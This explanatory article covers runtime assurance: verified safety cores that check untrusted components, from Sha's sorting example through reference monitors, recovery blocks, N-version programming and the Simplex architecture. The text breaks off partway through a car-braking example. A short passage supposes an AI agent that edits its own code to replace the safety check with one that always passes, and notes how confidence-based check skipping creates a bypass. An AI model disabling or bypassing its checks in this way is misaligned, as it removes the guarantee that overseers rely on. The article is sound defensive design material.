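# Runtime assurance: running unverified improvements inside a verified safety core

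## What runtime assurance is

Runtime assurance is a way of building a system so that it stays safe even if its most capable part is wrong. That part does most of the system's work, but nobody has proved it correct. A smaller part, which engineers have proved correct, checks the capable part while the system runs and takes over when a check fails. According to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), this approach is attractive in practice because the safety proof gets no harder as the capable part grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change that part.

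Some parts of a system cannot be verified. Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), gives the example of a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, but the pump still has to be safe. Neural networks pose a similar problem. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts as still infeasible, and proposes run-time checks to cover what cannot be verified in advance.

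### A sort that nobody has proved correct

Sha explains the idea with the example of a programmer who has two programs for sorting a list. BubbleSort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until none remain out of order. It is short and slow, and the programmer has proved it correct. ComplexFastSort is fast but complicated, and the programmer could not prove it correct. Bubble sort's work grows with the square of the list's length, n, while a good fast sort's grows with n log n. For a million items, bubble sort can take half a trillion comparisons, while a good fast sort takes about twenty million.

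Sha's design uses both programs and runs them in separate virtual machines, so neither can access the other's memory. A small verified object called "permute" sits between ComplexFastSort and the list. It lets ComplexFastSort move items but not alter, add or delete them. Once ComplexFastSort has finished, permute checks that no item is greater than the one after it, which takes n − 1 comparisons for n items. A timer, set from ComplexFastSort's claimed speed, limits how long the system waits for it to finish.

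When ComplexFastSort works correctly, it sorts the list 9, 4, 6, 3, 8 into 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. All four neighbouring pairs are in order, so the system outputs the list.

Now suppose a bug makes ComplexFastSort return 3, 4, 8, 6, 9. The third comparison, 8 against 6, fails, so the wrapper discards the answer and BubbleSort sorts the items. If ComplexFastSort falls into an endless loop, there is never a finished list to check, but the timer runs out and BubbleSort takes over. BubbleSort could even start from the list as ComplexFastSort left it, provided it still holds the same five numbers.

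The final list is correct whatever ComplexFastSort does. It either comes from BubbleSort, which has been proved correct, or comes from ComplexFastSort and is in order with exactly the items that went in. Only one list fits that description. If two ordered lists have the same items, counting repeats, both must begin with the smallest item. Removing that item from each leaves two ordered lists that again have the same items, so the argument repeats until nothing is left. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) uses the same two conditions as the entire contract for a sorting program. Both are necessary, because a program that overwrote the list with five zeros would pass the order check, and a program that did nothing would keep the right items.

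The argument doesn't depend on how ComplexFastSort works. Sha points out that it holds for any sorting component, including a person moving the items by hand.

Lecture slides based on *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, by Sha of the University of Illinois, illustrate the design with an exam question. A student, Joe, can certainly write bubble sort but has only an even chance of getting quicksort right. A fast, correct program earns an A, a slow, correct one a B, and an incorrect one an F. If Joe submits quicksort alone, he has an even chance of an A or an F. Bubble sort alone guarantees a B. If he submits quicksort with a check and bubble sort as a fallback, he gets an A half the time and a B otherwise. The design concentrates proof effort on correctness, which is critical, rather than speed, which is only desirable.

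### The parts and their names

ComplexFastSort is the *untrusted component*. It does the sorting, and its author may change it without proving anything. The *trusted core* is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. In the sort, that means permute, the timer, the switch between the two programs, BubbleSort, and the virtual machines that keep the programs apart. The *decision module* is the part of the core that decides whether the untrusted component's next action may go ahead. Here it is the order check and the timer. BubbleSort is the *fallback*, the simple behaviour that takes over when the decision module refuses an action. It belongs to the core because nothing checks its output.

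An *invariant* is a condition that must hold at every moment of a run. One invariant of Sha's sort is that the list holds the items it started with. Being in order is not an invariant, because a half-finished sort is usually out of order.

These parts often have other names. Hobbs and colleagues call the two controllers primary and backup. *GURU* (2026), a system for automating engineering and operations work, uses learned agents as the untrusted component and validated algorithms as the fallback, with a rules engine between them as the decision module.

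Sha lists three requirements for the core. Faults in the untrusted component must not be able to corrupt it (Sha calls this "protection"). The fallback must get to run in time. And it must keep working correctly under all the faults the designers have agreed to guard against.

### What a proof adds to testing

Verifying the core means proving that it meets a stated requirement on every possible input, whereas testing tries only some inputs. The difference matters even for programs that people use every day, as the history of TimSort shows.

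Tim Peters wrote TimSort for the programming language Python in 2002, and Java and Android later adopted it. Stijn de Gouw and Frank de Boer put the number of machines that use it well into the billions. TimSort divides a list into stretches that are already in order, keeps their lengths on a stack, and merges them. Its designers intended every length on the stack to exceed the one after it, and also to exceed the following two added together. The program relies on this invariant when it decides how much space to reserve for the stack.

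*Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt to prove the Java version correct, which revealed that the invariant can break. Say the stack holds 120, 80, 25, 20 and a stretch of length 30 arrives. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges the 25 and the 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45, 30. It then checks only the top three lengths, which satisfy the invariant, and stops, even though 120 is less than 80 + 45. On a specially built list of 67,108,864 items, the stack outgrew its space and the program crashed. According to CWI, the Amsterdam institute where de Gouw did the work, the bug had been known since 2013, and an earlier fix was wrong.

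The team repaired the program and proved that the new version always finishes and never crashes. They did not prove that it sorts. A proof covers every input, but only for the stated requirement.

If TimSort had been running inside Sha's wrapper, the crash would only have delayed the result. But the delay could have been long, because the fallback, bubble sort, can need about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ comparisons for a list of that length, or 26 days at a billion per second. Sha's remedy is a faster verified fallback, and sorting now has one. The verified programs in *Efficient Verified Implementation of Introsort and Pdqsort* (2020) run as fast as the standard library versions they copy. Sorting therefore hardly needs the wrapper any more, but the design is still worth the trouble for tasks that no verified component does well.

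A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens ("no list goes out unsorted"), so every violation happens at a definite moment, when a check can catch it. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens ("the sort finishes"). No finite part of a run can violate it, so a check can't catch a violation, which is why Sha's wrapper needs a deadline.

### Four things a core can check

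In Sha's sorting example, the system checks a finished result before anyone uses it. Engineers call this an *acceptance test*. It requires a written description of a right answer and a test that is simpler than the work itself. The system must also be able to hold the answer until it has been checked, and discard it without harm. Many tasks lack such a description or test. For example, no short program can check whether a translated contract means what the original meant.

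A command to a motor or a rudder cannot be delayed, and often nobody can tell whether it is correct. A core can still check the state the command would lead to. Sha's Simplex architecture rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others without proof that they are correct.

The test has to cover more than the next moment. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but is certain to crash. A car at speed v and distance d from the wall, with brakes that can slow it at a rate a, can stop in time only if v² ≤ 2ad. With hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, this car would need about 125 metres. The states from which the fallback can keep the system safe forever form the *recoverable set*. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw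 has the decision module accept the untrusted command only if the resulting state is recoverable, and otherwise use the fallback's command.

To apply the rule, the core needs sensor readings, an estimate of the current state, and a model of the physical system, including details such as the vehicle's mass and the sensors' accuracy. If the model is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. The core also has to act early enough. In *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, the decision module looks ahead by 2Δ, where Δ is the longest time allowed between runs of the fallback. If any behaviour of the untrusted component could make the system unsafe within that time, the fallback takes over and runs at least once before the system could become unsafe.

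A core can also check *code before it runs*. Instead of supervising each move that ComplexFastSort makes, the core could read its code once and refuse any program with an instruction that does more than move items. An *admission check* needs a property that the checker can determine from the program's text, such as whether it contains only permitted instructions. No checker can determine for every program whether it will finish. The checker will reject some harmless programs that it cannot analyze, and the code must not change between the check and the run.

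Finally, a core can check a *proposed change to the system*, such as a new access rule or a new version of the order check. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies this to AI agents that manage cloud infrastructure, using a gate to examine each change an agent proposes before it takes effect. Unlike a bad sort, which spoils one list, a bad change stays in place and affects everything the system does afterwards. The core therefore needs a complete description of the change and a statement of what must remain true on every later run. It must also be the only route by which a change can take effect. The gate in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* enforces its procedure, but its judgement of whether a change is a mistake is still probabilistic.

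### When the untrusted component changes

An untrusted component can try again after a rejection, so a check's small error rate can become a large chance of failure. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a check that wrongly admits a bad action 5 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent and every proposed action is bad, the chance that at least one gets through within k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. The chance is 40 per cent after ten attempts and 92 per cent after fifty, even if nobody intends harm.

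Their remedy is to have the core compute the whole set of actions it will allow, instead of judging candidates one at a time. The guarantee bounds the chance that this set contains any bad action, so it holds however many candidates are tried. Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of a safety violation over a whole run is at most Γ + Σεₜ + η. Here Γ is the chance that the core's estimate of the state is wrong at some point, εₜ is the chance that it computes the allowed set incorrectly at step t, and η is the risk remaining in the original safety case. If the computation is deterministic, as in Sha's order check, every εₜ is zero.

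That bound does not depend on the untrusted component. Its owners can retrain it or replace it mid-run, even with something built to do harm, and the bound stays the same. A worse component only makes the fallback run more often.

This works only if the component cannot bypass the check, and if the state estimate, the computation of the allowed set and the fallback all remain unchanged since they were proved correct. It is easy to create a bypass by accident. For example, if the core skips the check whenever the component reports high confidence, a component that always reports high confidence is never checked.

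Sha's sort easily meets the second condition because ComplexFastSort can only move items in a list. An AI agent with permission to edit its own code might not meet it. If ComplexFastSort could edit the program it is part of, it could replace the order check with a line that always returns true, perhaps only to save time. The program would then output any list that ComplexFastSort failed to sort. Sha's argument and the theorem of Wan and colleagues hold for any untrusted component that cannot modify the core, so they don't cover one that can.

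## Reference monitors, recovery blocks and N-version programming in the 1970s and 1980s

In 1972, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and many of them would run programs they had written themselves. It worried that a hostile user could write a program that altered the operating system and switched off its security controls. A panel of specialists studied the problem, and the consultant James Anderson compiled their work in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The panel doubted that a system could be secured by attacking it to find holes and then patching them. Every known team of testers had broken in so far, and a failed attack would not have shown whether the system was secure.

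### Three requirements for a reference monitor

The panel proposed building security around a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. The monitor looks up each attempt in a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell lists the permitted uses, such as reading or writing. The monitor is a decision module, and the users' programs are the untrusted component.

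Anderson required the monitor to be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The monitor must always be invoked. Otherwise, a user who isn't allowed to read a file could read it through a more privileged program that the monitor doesn't check. If a program must be exempt, Anderson counts it as part of the security mechanism, so it too has to be tamper-proof and small.

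Tamper-proofing stops attacks on the monitor itself. Without it, a program could add an entry to the table or switch the check off.

The limit on size addresses unnoticed flaws and "trap doors", hidden entry points planted during development. Analysts can rule these out only if they can examine the whole mechanism, as researchers did decades later with the seL4 operating-system kernel. Anderson also worried about compilers, which could insert a trap door into a program whose source code had none.

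Anderson applied the requirements to a real system, the HIS 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs needed GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the register's check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS III itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several attackers had already broken into GCOS III. Anderson thought every other commercial system was open to similar criticism.

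Even a perfect monitor depends on the system identifying each user correctly, the hardware working, and someone guarding the building and the communication lines. The monitor also enforces whatever the table contains, so if an entry grants access to the wrong person, the monitor will allow that access every time.

### Recovery blocks

When a reference monitor refuses a request, nothing happens, which is usually the safe outcome for a secret file. A radar tracker can't just do nothing. It needs another way to produce an answer, and Brian Randell's group at Newcastle University worked on that problem. Randell's *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975, reprinted 1978) was concerned with design errors left in finished software, and not only with hardware that breaks down. Its solution was the *recovery block*, which contains a main program (the primary), one or more substitutes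 (the alternates) and an acceptance test. Simcox (1988), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, a survey for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, sets out how it runs:

1. Save the current state.
2. Run the primary.
3. Apply the acceptance test to the result.
4. If the result passes, discard the saved state and carry on.
5. If it fails, restore the saved state, run the next alternate and go back to step 3.
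6. If no alternates remain, report failure.

In a program that finds square roots, the primary could use Newton's method, which is fast, and the alternate could use bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the answer. The acceptance test squares the answer and compares it with the original number. A time limit covers the case where the primary never finishes.

In a recovery block, the alternate needs no proof, unlike bubble sort in Sha's example, because the acceptance test checks its answer too. The trusted core consists of the acceptance test and the machinery that saves and restores the state. Without a proven alternate, however, the block can run out of alternates and have no answer.

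Simcox points out that this design is useful when software changes often. The primary can be a new release and the alternate the previous one, so the system automatically returns to the previous release whenever the new one fails the test.

Programmers can nest recovery blocks. An alternate may itself be a recovery block with its own test and alternates. If the inner block fails, the outer one restores the state it saved and tries its next alternate.

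Recovery is harder when processes run side by side and exchange data. Suppose processes A and B exchange data at 12:01, 12:03 and 12:05. A saves its state at 12:00 and 12:04, and B saves its state at 12:02. At 12:06, A fails its acceptance test and returns to its 12:04 state. That undoes the 12:05 exchange, so B has to return to its 12:02 state. B's return undoes the 12:03 exchange, on which A's 12:04 state depends, so A has to go back to 12:00. That undoes the 12:01 exchange, and B, which has no earlier saved state, has to start again from the beginning. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, recall that the 1975 paper named this the "domino effect" and proposed "conversations" to prevent it. Processes that enter a conversation save their states, exchange data only with each other, and leave together. If a failure occurs inside the conversation, they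 return only to the states they saved on entering it.

With conversations, the designer must decide in advance which processes may communicate and when. The alternative is to record every exchange and search for a consistent set of saved states after a failure. Simcox prefers conversations because the search can disable much of the system at a time the designer doesn't control. Neither method can undo a message already sent to a system with no saved state. Designers need a separate way to repair the damage in those cases, which can be difficult to devise.

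### When the acceptance test is wrong

Suppose the square-root test accepts an answer y for the number x whenever (y² − x)/x is less than 0.00001. For x = 9 it accepts 3, but it also accepts 0, because (0 − 9)/9 is −1. The programmer forgot to take the absolute value. Even with that fixed, the test accepts −3, which is wrong if the specification asked for the positive root.

The original idea was that an acceptance test need only decide whether a result was acceptable, without guaranteeing that it was correct. Simcox used a simple model to argue that this may not be good enough. Let p be the chance that a module (the primary or its single alternate) gives a wrong answer, and q the chance that the test makes a mistake, either by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. The test accepts a right answer from the primary with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). It rejects the primary's answer,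 right or wrong, with probability p + q − 2pq, and then the alternate has the same chance of success. If all these errors are independent, the block succeeds with probability

(1 − p)(1 − q)(1 + p + q − 2pq).

With p at 1 per cent and a perfect test, the block fails once in 10,000 runs. If the test is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the block fails about five times. If the test is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it fails about 128 times, more than the 100 failures expected from the primary alone. Most of those 128 failures are at least visible, because the block rejects both answers.

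### The naval command-and-control trial

The Newcastle group also tried recovery blocks on a realistic system. Anderson, Barrett and colleagues (1985) describe the trial in *Software Fault Tolerance*, and Simcox gives the figures. (This is Tom Anderson, not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 study.) The system was a naval command-and-control program of about 8,000 lines, with 14 concurrent activities. It took in simulated radar, sonar and navigation data, and an operator used it to direct helicopter attacks on a submarine. Special hardware saved and restored the program's state quickly.

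The team ran the system 60 times in each of three phases. In the first phase, the recovery blocks dealt with 68 per cent of the errors that would have caused a failure. The figure was 53 per cent in the second phase and 81 per cent in the third, for an average of about 67 per cent. The mean time between failures rose from 0.31 hours to 0.74 hours. Both times are short partly because the team ran the simulation in a fast mode that skipped quiet periods.

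The acceptance tests and alternates added about 60 per cent to the application software, and the program took 40 per cent longer to run. The recovery machinery also had faults, which the team had to correct between phases. Without the failures it caused, the average would have been 72 per cent. The team could not repeat a run exactly, so the differences between phases may not mean much. Even so, recovery blocks in the trial more than doubled the time between failures in a program with many interacting parts, though they failed to prevent about a third of the potential failures.

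### Voting instead of testing

Many tasks have no good acceptance test. In the late 1970s Algirdas Avizienis and L. Chen, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed *N-version programming*, which doesn't need one. Several teams write the same program separately from one specification. All the versions run on each input, and a voter takes the majority answer. Avizienis pointed out that the same voting procedure can serve any task, whereas an acceptance test is specific to one task.

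Engineers had long done the same with hardware, where three copies of a part rarely wear out at the same moment. If three versions each fail independently with probability p, a majority fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is about three in a million when p is one in a thousand.

One practical difficulty with voting is that two old versions can outvote a corrected third. Voting also requires tasks with a single right answer. Simcox describes a trial with 16 student programs for managing parcel deliveries, in which different versions could give different correct answers to the same input. A majority vote may well do worse then than one version alone.

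But the calculation depends on independence, which nobody had properly tested. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986).

### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

Twenty-seven students at the two universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program read radar data, evaluated 15 conditions (for instance, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs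 and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs. The average failure rate was about 0.0007.

Knight and Leveson tested whether the programs failed independently, using each program's failure rate pᵢ. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is calculated similarly, and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that two or more programs should then fail on 127 of the million inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level. On two of the inputs, eight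 programs failed together.

The students had made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in the limited precision that the programs used. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from different universities shared faults. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

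Voting still helped. According to Simcox, a later analysis of all 2,925 groups of three versions found an average failure rate of 37 in a million, compared with 698 in a million for a single version. If single versions had failed independently at that rate, a group of three would have failed only about 1.5 times in a million. The usual calculation, which assumes independence, therefore underestimated the failure rate by a factor of roughly 25.

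Two versions can be enough if the system can stop in a safe state. Simcox reports that when the researchers ran the programs in pairs, more than 99 per cent of errors showed up as a disagreement. Swedish State Railways was already relying on this in the Gothenburg area, where it ran two signalling programs together. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red, which is a fairly easy fallback to trust.

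### The dispute

Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment in a series of papers. They argued that a classroom exercise was not proper N-version programming, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own study at UCLA, six teams had written a flight-control program in six languages, and the researchers had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance.

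Knight and Leveson replied about four years after the original paper, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but had never tested whether the programs failed independently. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also said that their students' programs had failed far less often than the earlier UCLA programs with published failure rates, and that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and dictated many of the algorithms, which left the six versions little room to differ. A NASA group that included Kelly had since written 20 programs at four universities and also rejected independence, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

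The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence, mainly because of the NASA result. It doesn't settle how strong the correlation would be among professional programmers working on a large system, and Knight and Leveson didn't claim it did. They had concluded that nobody should rely on N-version programming for extreme reliability where lives were at stake, but never that it was useless.

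### Why separate programmers fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee at NASA had already explained how this could happen. Their model starts from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. A trivial input has θ = 0, and a tricky one might have θ = 0.1.

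Pick two programmers at random. On an input with difficulty θ, both programs fail with probability θ², since neither programmer influenced the other. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that one program fails is E[θ] and the chance that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be (E[θ])². The model adds the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

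Suppose 1 per cent of inputs have θ = 0.1 and the rest have θ = 0. One program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 in a million. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher, because the first program fails only on hard inputs, where the second program's chance of failing is 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000. Three versions with a majority vote fail on 2.8 in 10,000 inputs, which is less than four times better than a single program. If failures were independent, the improvement would be more than 300 times.

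Adding versions lowers the failure rate, but slowly. In one illustrative case, Eckhardt and Lee found that 17 versions would be needed to bring the rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently. But on inputs that more than half of all programmers would get wrong, adding versions raises the failure rate because a wrong majority becomes more likely.

The model assumes that the versions are random draws from a single population. Teams that deliberately use different methods might find different inputs hard, and their programs could then fail together less often. AI coding agents have made it easier to try something like this. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to agents built on 23 different models, in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs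 passed the acceptance test. In another million random tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical error. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle, they used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

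Voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a threefold improvement, compared with about nineteenfold for the students' programs in 1986. The groups of three that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs on average and never on more than 419, which suggests that a single shared mistake caused nearly all the remaining failures. Changing the model, the vendor or the language did little to prevent that mistake.

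### Mistakes in the specification

All the versions in such a system start from one specification, and if it is wrong they can all be wrong together. Simcox describes a European nuclear project of the 1980s in which teams in England, Finland and Norway each wrote a version of a program for shutting down a reactor. After acceptance testing, the project compared the three versions on some 600,000 test cases and found seven faults. Six came from an ambiguous or incorrect customer specification and the seventh from a formal version of it. Two of the faults made the Finnish and Norwegian programs fail in the same way. If the English team had read the specification as the other two did, all three programs would have given the same wrong answer and the comparison would have missed these two faults.

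Writing the specification carefully doesn't remove the problem. Knight and Leveson had rewritten theirs after another group ran into ambiguities, and they believed that none of the shared faults they examined came from the specification. Forty years later, Ron and colleagues found that it was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, which caused some of the AI-written programs to fail.

Acceptance tests have the same weakness, because someone has to derive them from the specification or from the program. In another experiment Simcox reports, 24 students added checks to eight of the anti-missile programs. The checks detected just over half of the 26 known faults, and only a fifth of the detections came from checks based on the specification alone.

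Sha's sorting example avoids both difficulties because its fallback is proved correct and its specification is complete. An anti-missile or reactor-trip program has no such short, complete definition of a right answer, so a designer who wants a guarantee has to find something simpler to check.

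## The Simplex architecture of the 1990s

The Simplex architecture checks whether the fallback could still keep the plant (control engineers' term for the physical system) safe after a command, which is simpler than checking whether the command is correct. Lui Sha, Ragunathan Rajkumar and Michael Gagliardi built Simplex at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute so that factories could change control software while it was running, even if the new software had bugs.

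### Why plants kept outdated software

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, tell two stories from industry. In one, a company's research department found a way to improve a product's yield and quality and showed on a pilot plant that it worked. The main plant needed only a small software change, but the technician who wrote the software had left. When someone last tried to modify it, the whole process stopped, which cost thousands of dollars. The line manager persuaded the company not to try again.

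In the other story, a factory had controllers from five vendors when an old machine failed, and the best replacement came from yet another vendor. Nobody could predict how the new machine would affect the timing of the others, so the factory had to stop production to test it. Connecting the machine cost several times its purchase price.

Sha and colleagues thought this caution was reasonable, but it left factories and defense systems with old technology. *Evolving dependable real-time systems*, by the same three engineers, adds that commercial off-the-shelf components save money but force users to deal with vendor-driven upgrades, some of which will have bugs.

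### The upgrade paradox

The standard way to make such systems reliable was to run the same program on several computers and take the majority output. That protects against a broken computer but not against a bug, because every copy of the program has the same bug.

Voting also makes upgrades difficult. As in N-version programming, if engineers upgrade one of three computers, the two old controllers outvote the better one, and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two, the new controller wins every vote, and a bug in it brings the system down. Sha and colleagues called this the *upgrade paradox*.

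They solved this by no longer requiring the outputs to match. Two controllers are *analytically redundant* if both meet the same stated requirements, even if they behave differently. An airliner's oxygen masks are analytically redundant to its pressurized cabin because both deliver enough oxygen to keep the passengers alive. The requirements for a controller cover its inputs, its outputs and the state of the plant, but not its internal workings, so a new controller can use a different method.

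With three computers, one (the leader) controls the plant while the other two monitor whether it meets the requirements. If a majority of the monitors judge that it doesn't, they replace it. Sha and colleagues state that this happens within twice the longest sampling period after a violation becomes detectable, or 0.2 seconds if the slowest computer reads its sensors every 0.1 seconds. A single upgraded computer can therefore take control and improve performance, but is replaced if it proves faulty.

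### Operational, hazardous and mishap states

The requirements depend on dividing the plant's states into three classes. *Mishap states* involve damage or injury. *Operational states* are those the plant must be in to do its job. All others are *hazardous states*, which lie between the two.

The *safety margin* is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. For someone walking near a cliff, it is the distance to the edge. When the states are discrete, the margin is the smallest number of hazardous states between an operational state and a mishap. A childproof medicine bottle adds one such state, because the cap won't turn until someone pushes it down.

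Sha and colleagues also separate safety requirements, which exclude mishap states, from performance requirements, such as how quickly the plant responds and how closely it follows its target. The fallback has to meet only the safety requirements.

Some hazardous states, such as that of a speeding car two feet from a wall, are already outside the recoverable set. Engineers need a model of how the plant moves to find the set's boundary.

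### Upgrade transactions

Simplex replaces a controller in four stages, which Sha and colleagues call an *upgrade transaction*:

1. Create the new controller alongside the old one.
2. Give it live data and let it compute commands, but only monitor them.
3. Wait until its output settles or matches the old controller's closely enough.
4. Turn off the old controller's output and turn on the new one's.

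The wait in the third stage prevents a jolt when the new controller takes over. To replace several controllers together, the system waits for all of them to settle and then switches them at the same moment. If any switch fails, the system returns to the old set.

A trial run can't reveal every bug, so the decision module and fallback stay in place afterwards. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod hinged to a cart that must keep moving to hold the rod upright. They invited audience members to rewrite the controller as it ran and insert any bugs they liked. The team reported that the changes could improve the control but never make it worse.

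Simplex's designers also wanted engineers to be able to upgrade Simplex itself through trial runs, but a trial run is weaker evidence that this kind of upgrade is safe. A new decision module that accepts every command appears to work perfectly unless a dangerous command arrives during the trial. Once the new module is in use, no other module checks its decisions.

### Finding a recoverable set

In *Model Predictive Real-Time Monitoring of Linear Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2017) credit Seto and others with the original method for deciding when to switch. In *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) outline the calculation.

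Let x be a list of numbers that describes how far the plant is from its target. For the pendulum, these are the position and speed of the cart and the angle and turning speed of the rod. Let u be the command to the motor. The method assumes that the plant follows a linear equation,

ẋ = Ax + Bu,

where ẋ is the rate at which x changes, and A and B are matrices that engineers derive from the plant's physics. The fallback is also linear. It sets u = Kx, where K is a fixed matrix, so the equation becomes ẋ = (A + BK)x whenever the fallback is in control.

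Engineers then look for a symmetric matrix P that gives a quantity V = xᵀPx with two properties. V must be positive for every x except zero, which makes P *positive definite*, and it must decrease whenever the fallback is in control. V resembles the energy of a ball rolling to rest at the bottom of a bowl. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = xᵀ[(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK)]x,

so the matrix in square brackets has to make this expression negative for every x except zero.

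The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, the equivalent of an ellipse in any number of dimensions. If the state starts inside and V keeps falling, the state can never leave. The ellipsoid must also fit within the plant's physical limits. Engineers write each limit as aᵀx ≤ 1, where a is a list of constants, and every state in the ellipsoid satisfies that limit if aᵀP⁻¹a ≤ 1. The motor's maximum force gives limits of the same form, because the fallback's command is Kx. Every state in the ellipsoid is then safe, and the fallback can keep the plant safe forever from any of them, so the ellipsoid is a recoverable set. Standard software can find a K and P that make the ellipsoid as large as possible.

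A cart on a straight track gives a small example. Let x₁ be its position in metres from the centre and x₂ its velocity. The track ends 1 metre from the centre on each side, and the motor can accelerate the cart by up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. The fallback sets the acceleration to −x₁ − x₂, which pushes the cart towards the centre and damps its motion. One suitable choice of V is

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.8x₁x₂ + 0.8x₂².

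Under the fallback, dV/dt is −0.8(x₁² + x₂²), which is negative unless the cart is at rest in the centre. The ellipse V ≤ 1 just touches the two ends of the track, and inside it the fallback never needs an acceleration of more than about 1.22 m/s².

Suppose the cart is 0.5 metres to the right of the centre and moving right at 0.5 m/s, so V is 0.70. The decision module runs every 0.1 seconds. If the untrusted component requests 1 m/s² to the right, V will be 0.92 at the next check, so the decision module allows it. A request for 1.5 m/s² would take V just above 1, so the module refuses it and the fallback takes over while the cart is still inside the ellipse.

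An older version of the check does not use the actual command. Engineers calculate in advance how far any possible command could move the state in one period, and the fallback takes over whenever the state is within that distance of the edge. This needs less computation at run time, but in this example the fallback would take control of the cart even if the untrusted component had commanded it to slow down.

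The ellipsoid also excludes some recoverable states. If the cart is at 0.8 metres and moving outwards at 0.5 m/s, V is 1.29, so the check treats the state as unrecoverable, although the fallback would stop the cart at about 0.91 metres. Bak and colleagues give two reasons for such exclusions: the method doesn't let the fallback use a motor at its limit, and an ellipsoid is often a poor fit for the true recoverable set. The second problem grows with the number of dimensions. A ball fills 79 per cent of the square around it in two dimensions, but about 0.25 per cent of the box around it in ten.

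Simulating every state in advance would avoid the problem of shape, but it takes too long. Bak and colleagues calculate that, at a microsecond per simulation, it would take 317 million years for a plant with 11 variables and 100 values for each. Instead, they let the state leave the ellipsoid if a quick calculation during the run shows that the fallback can bring it back without breaking a limit. On the pendulum, this enlarged the region where the untrusted controller could operate by 227 per cent, compared with a best possible improvement of 247 per cent according to their simulations.

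### A car approaching an obstacle

The same rule is easier to understand for a car whose fallback is to brake hard. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², and the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds. The untrusted component outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s².

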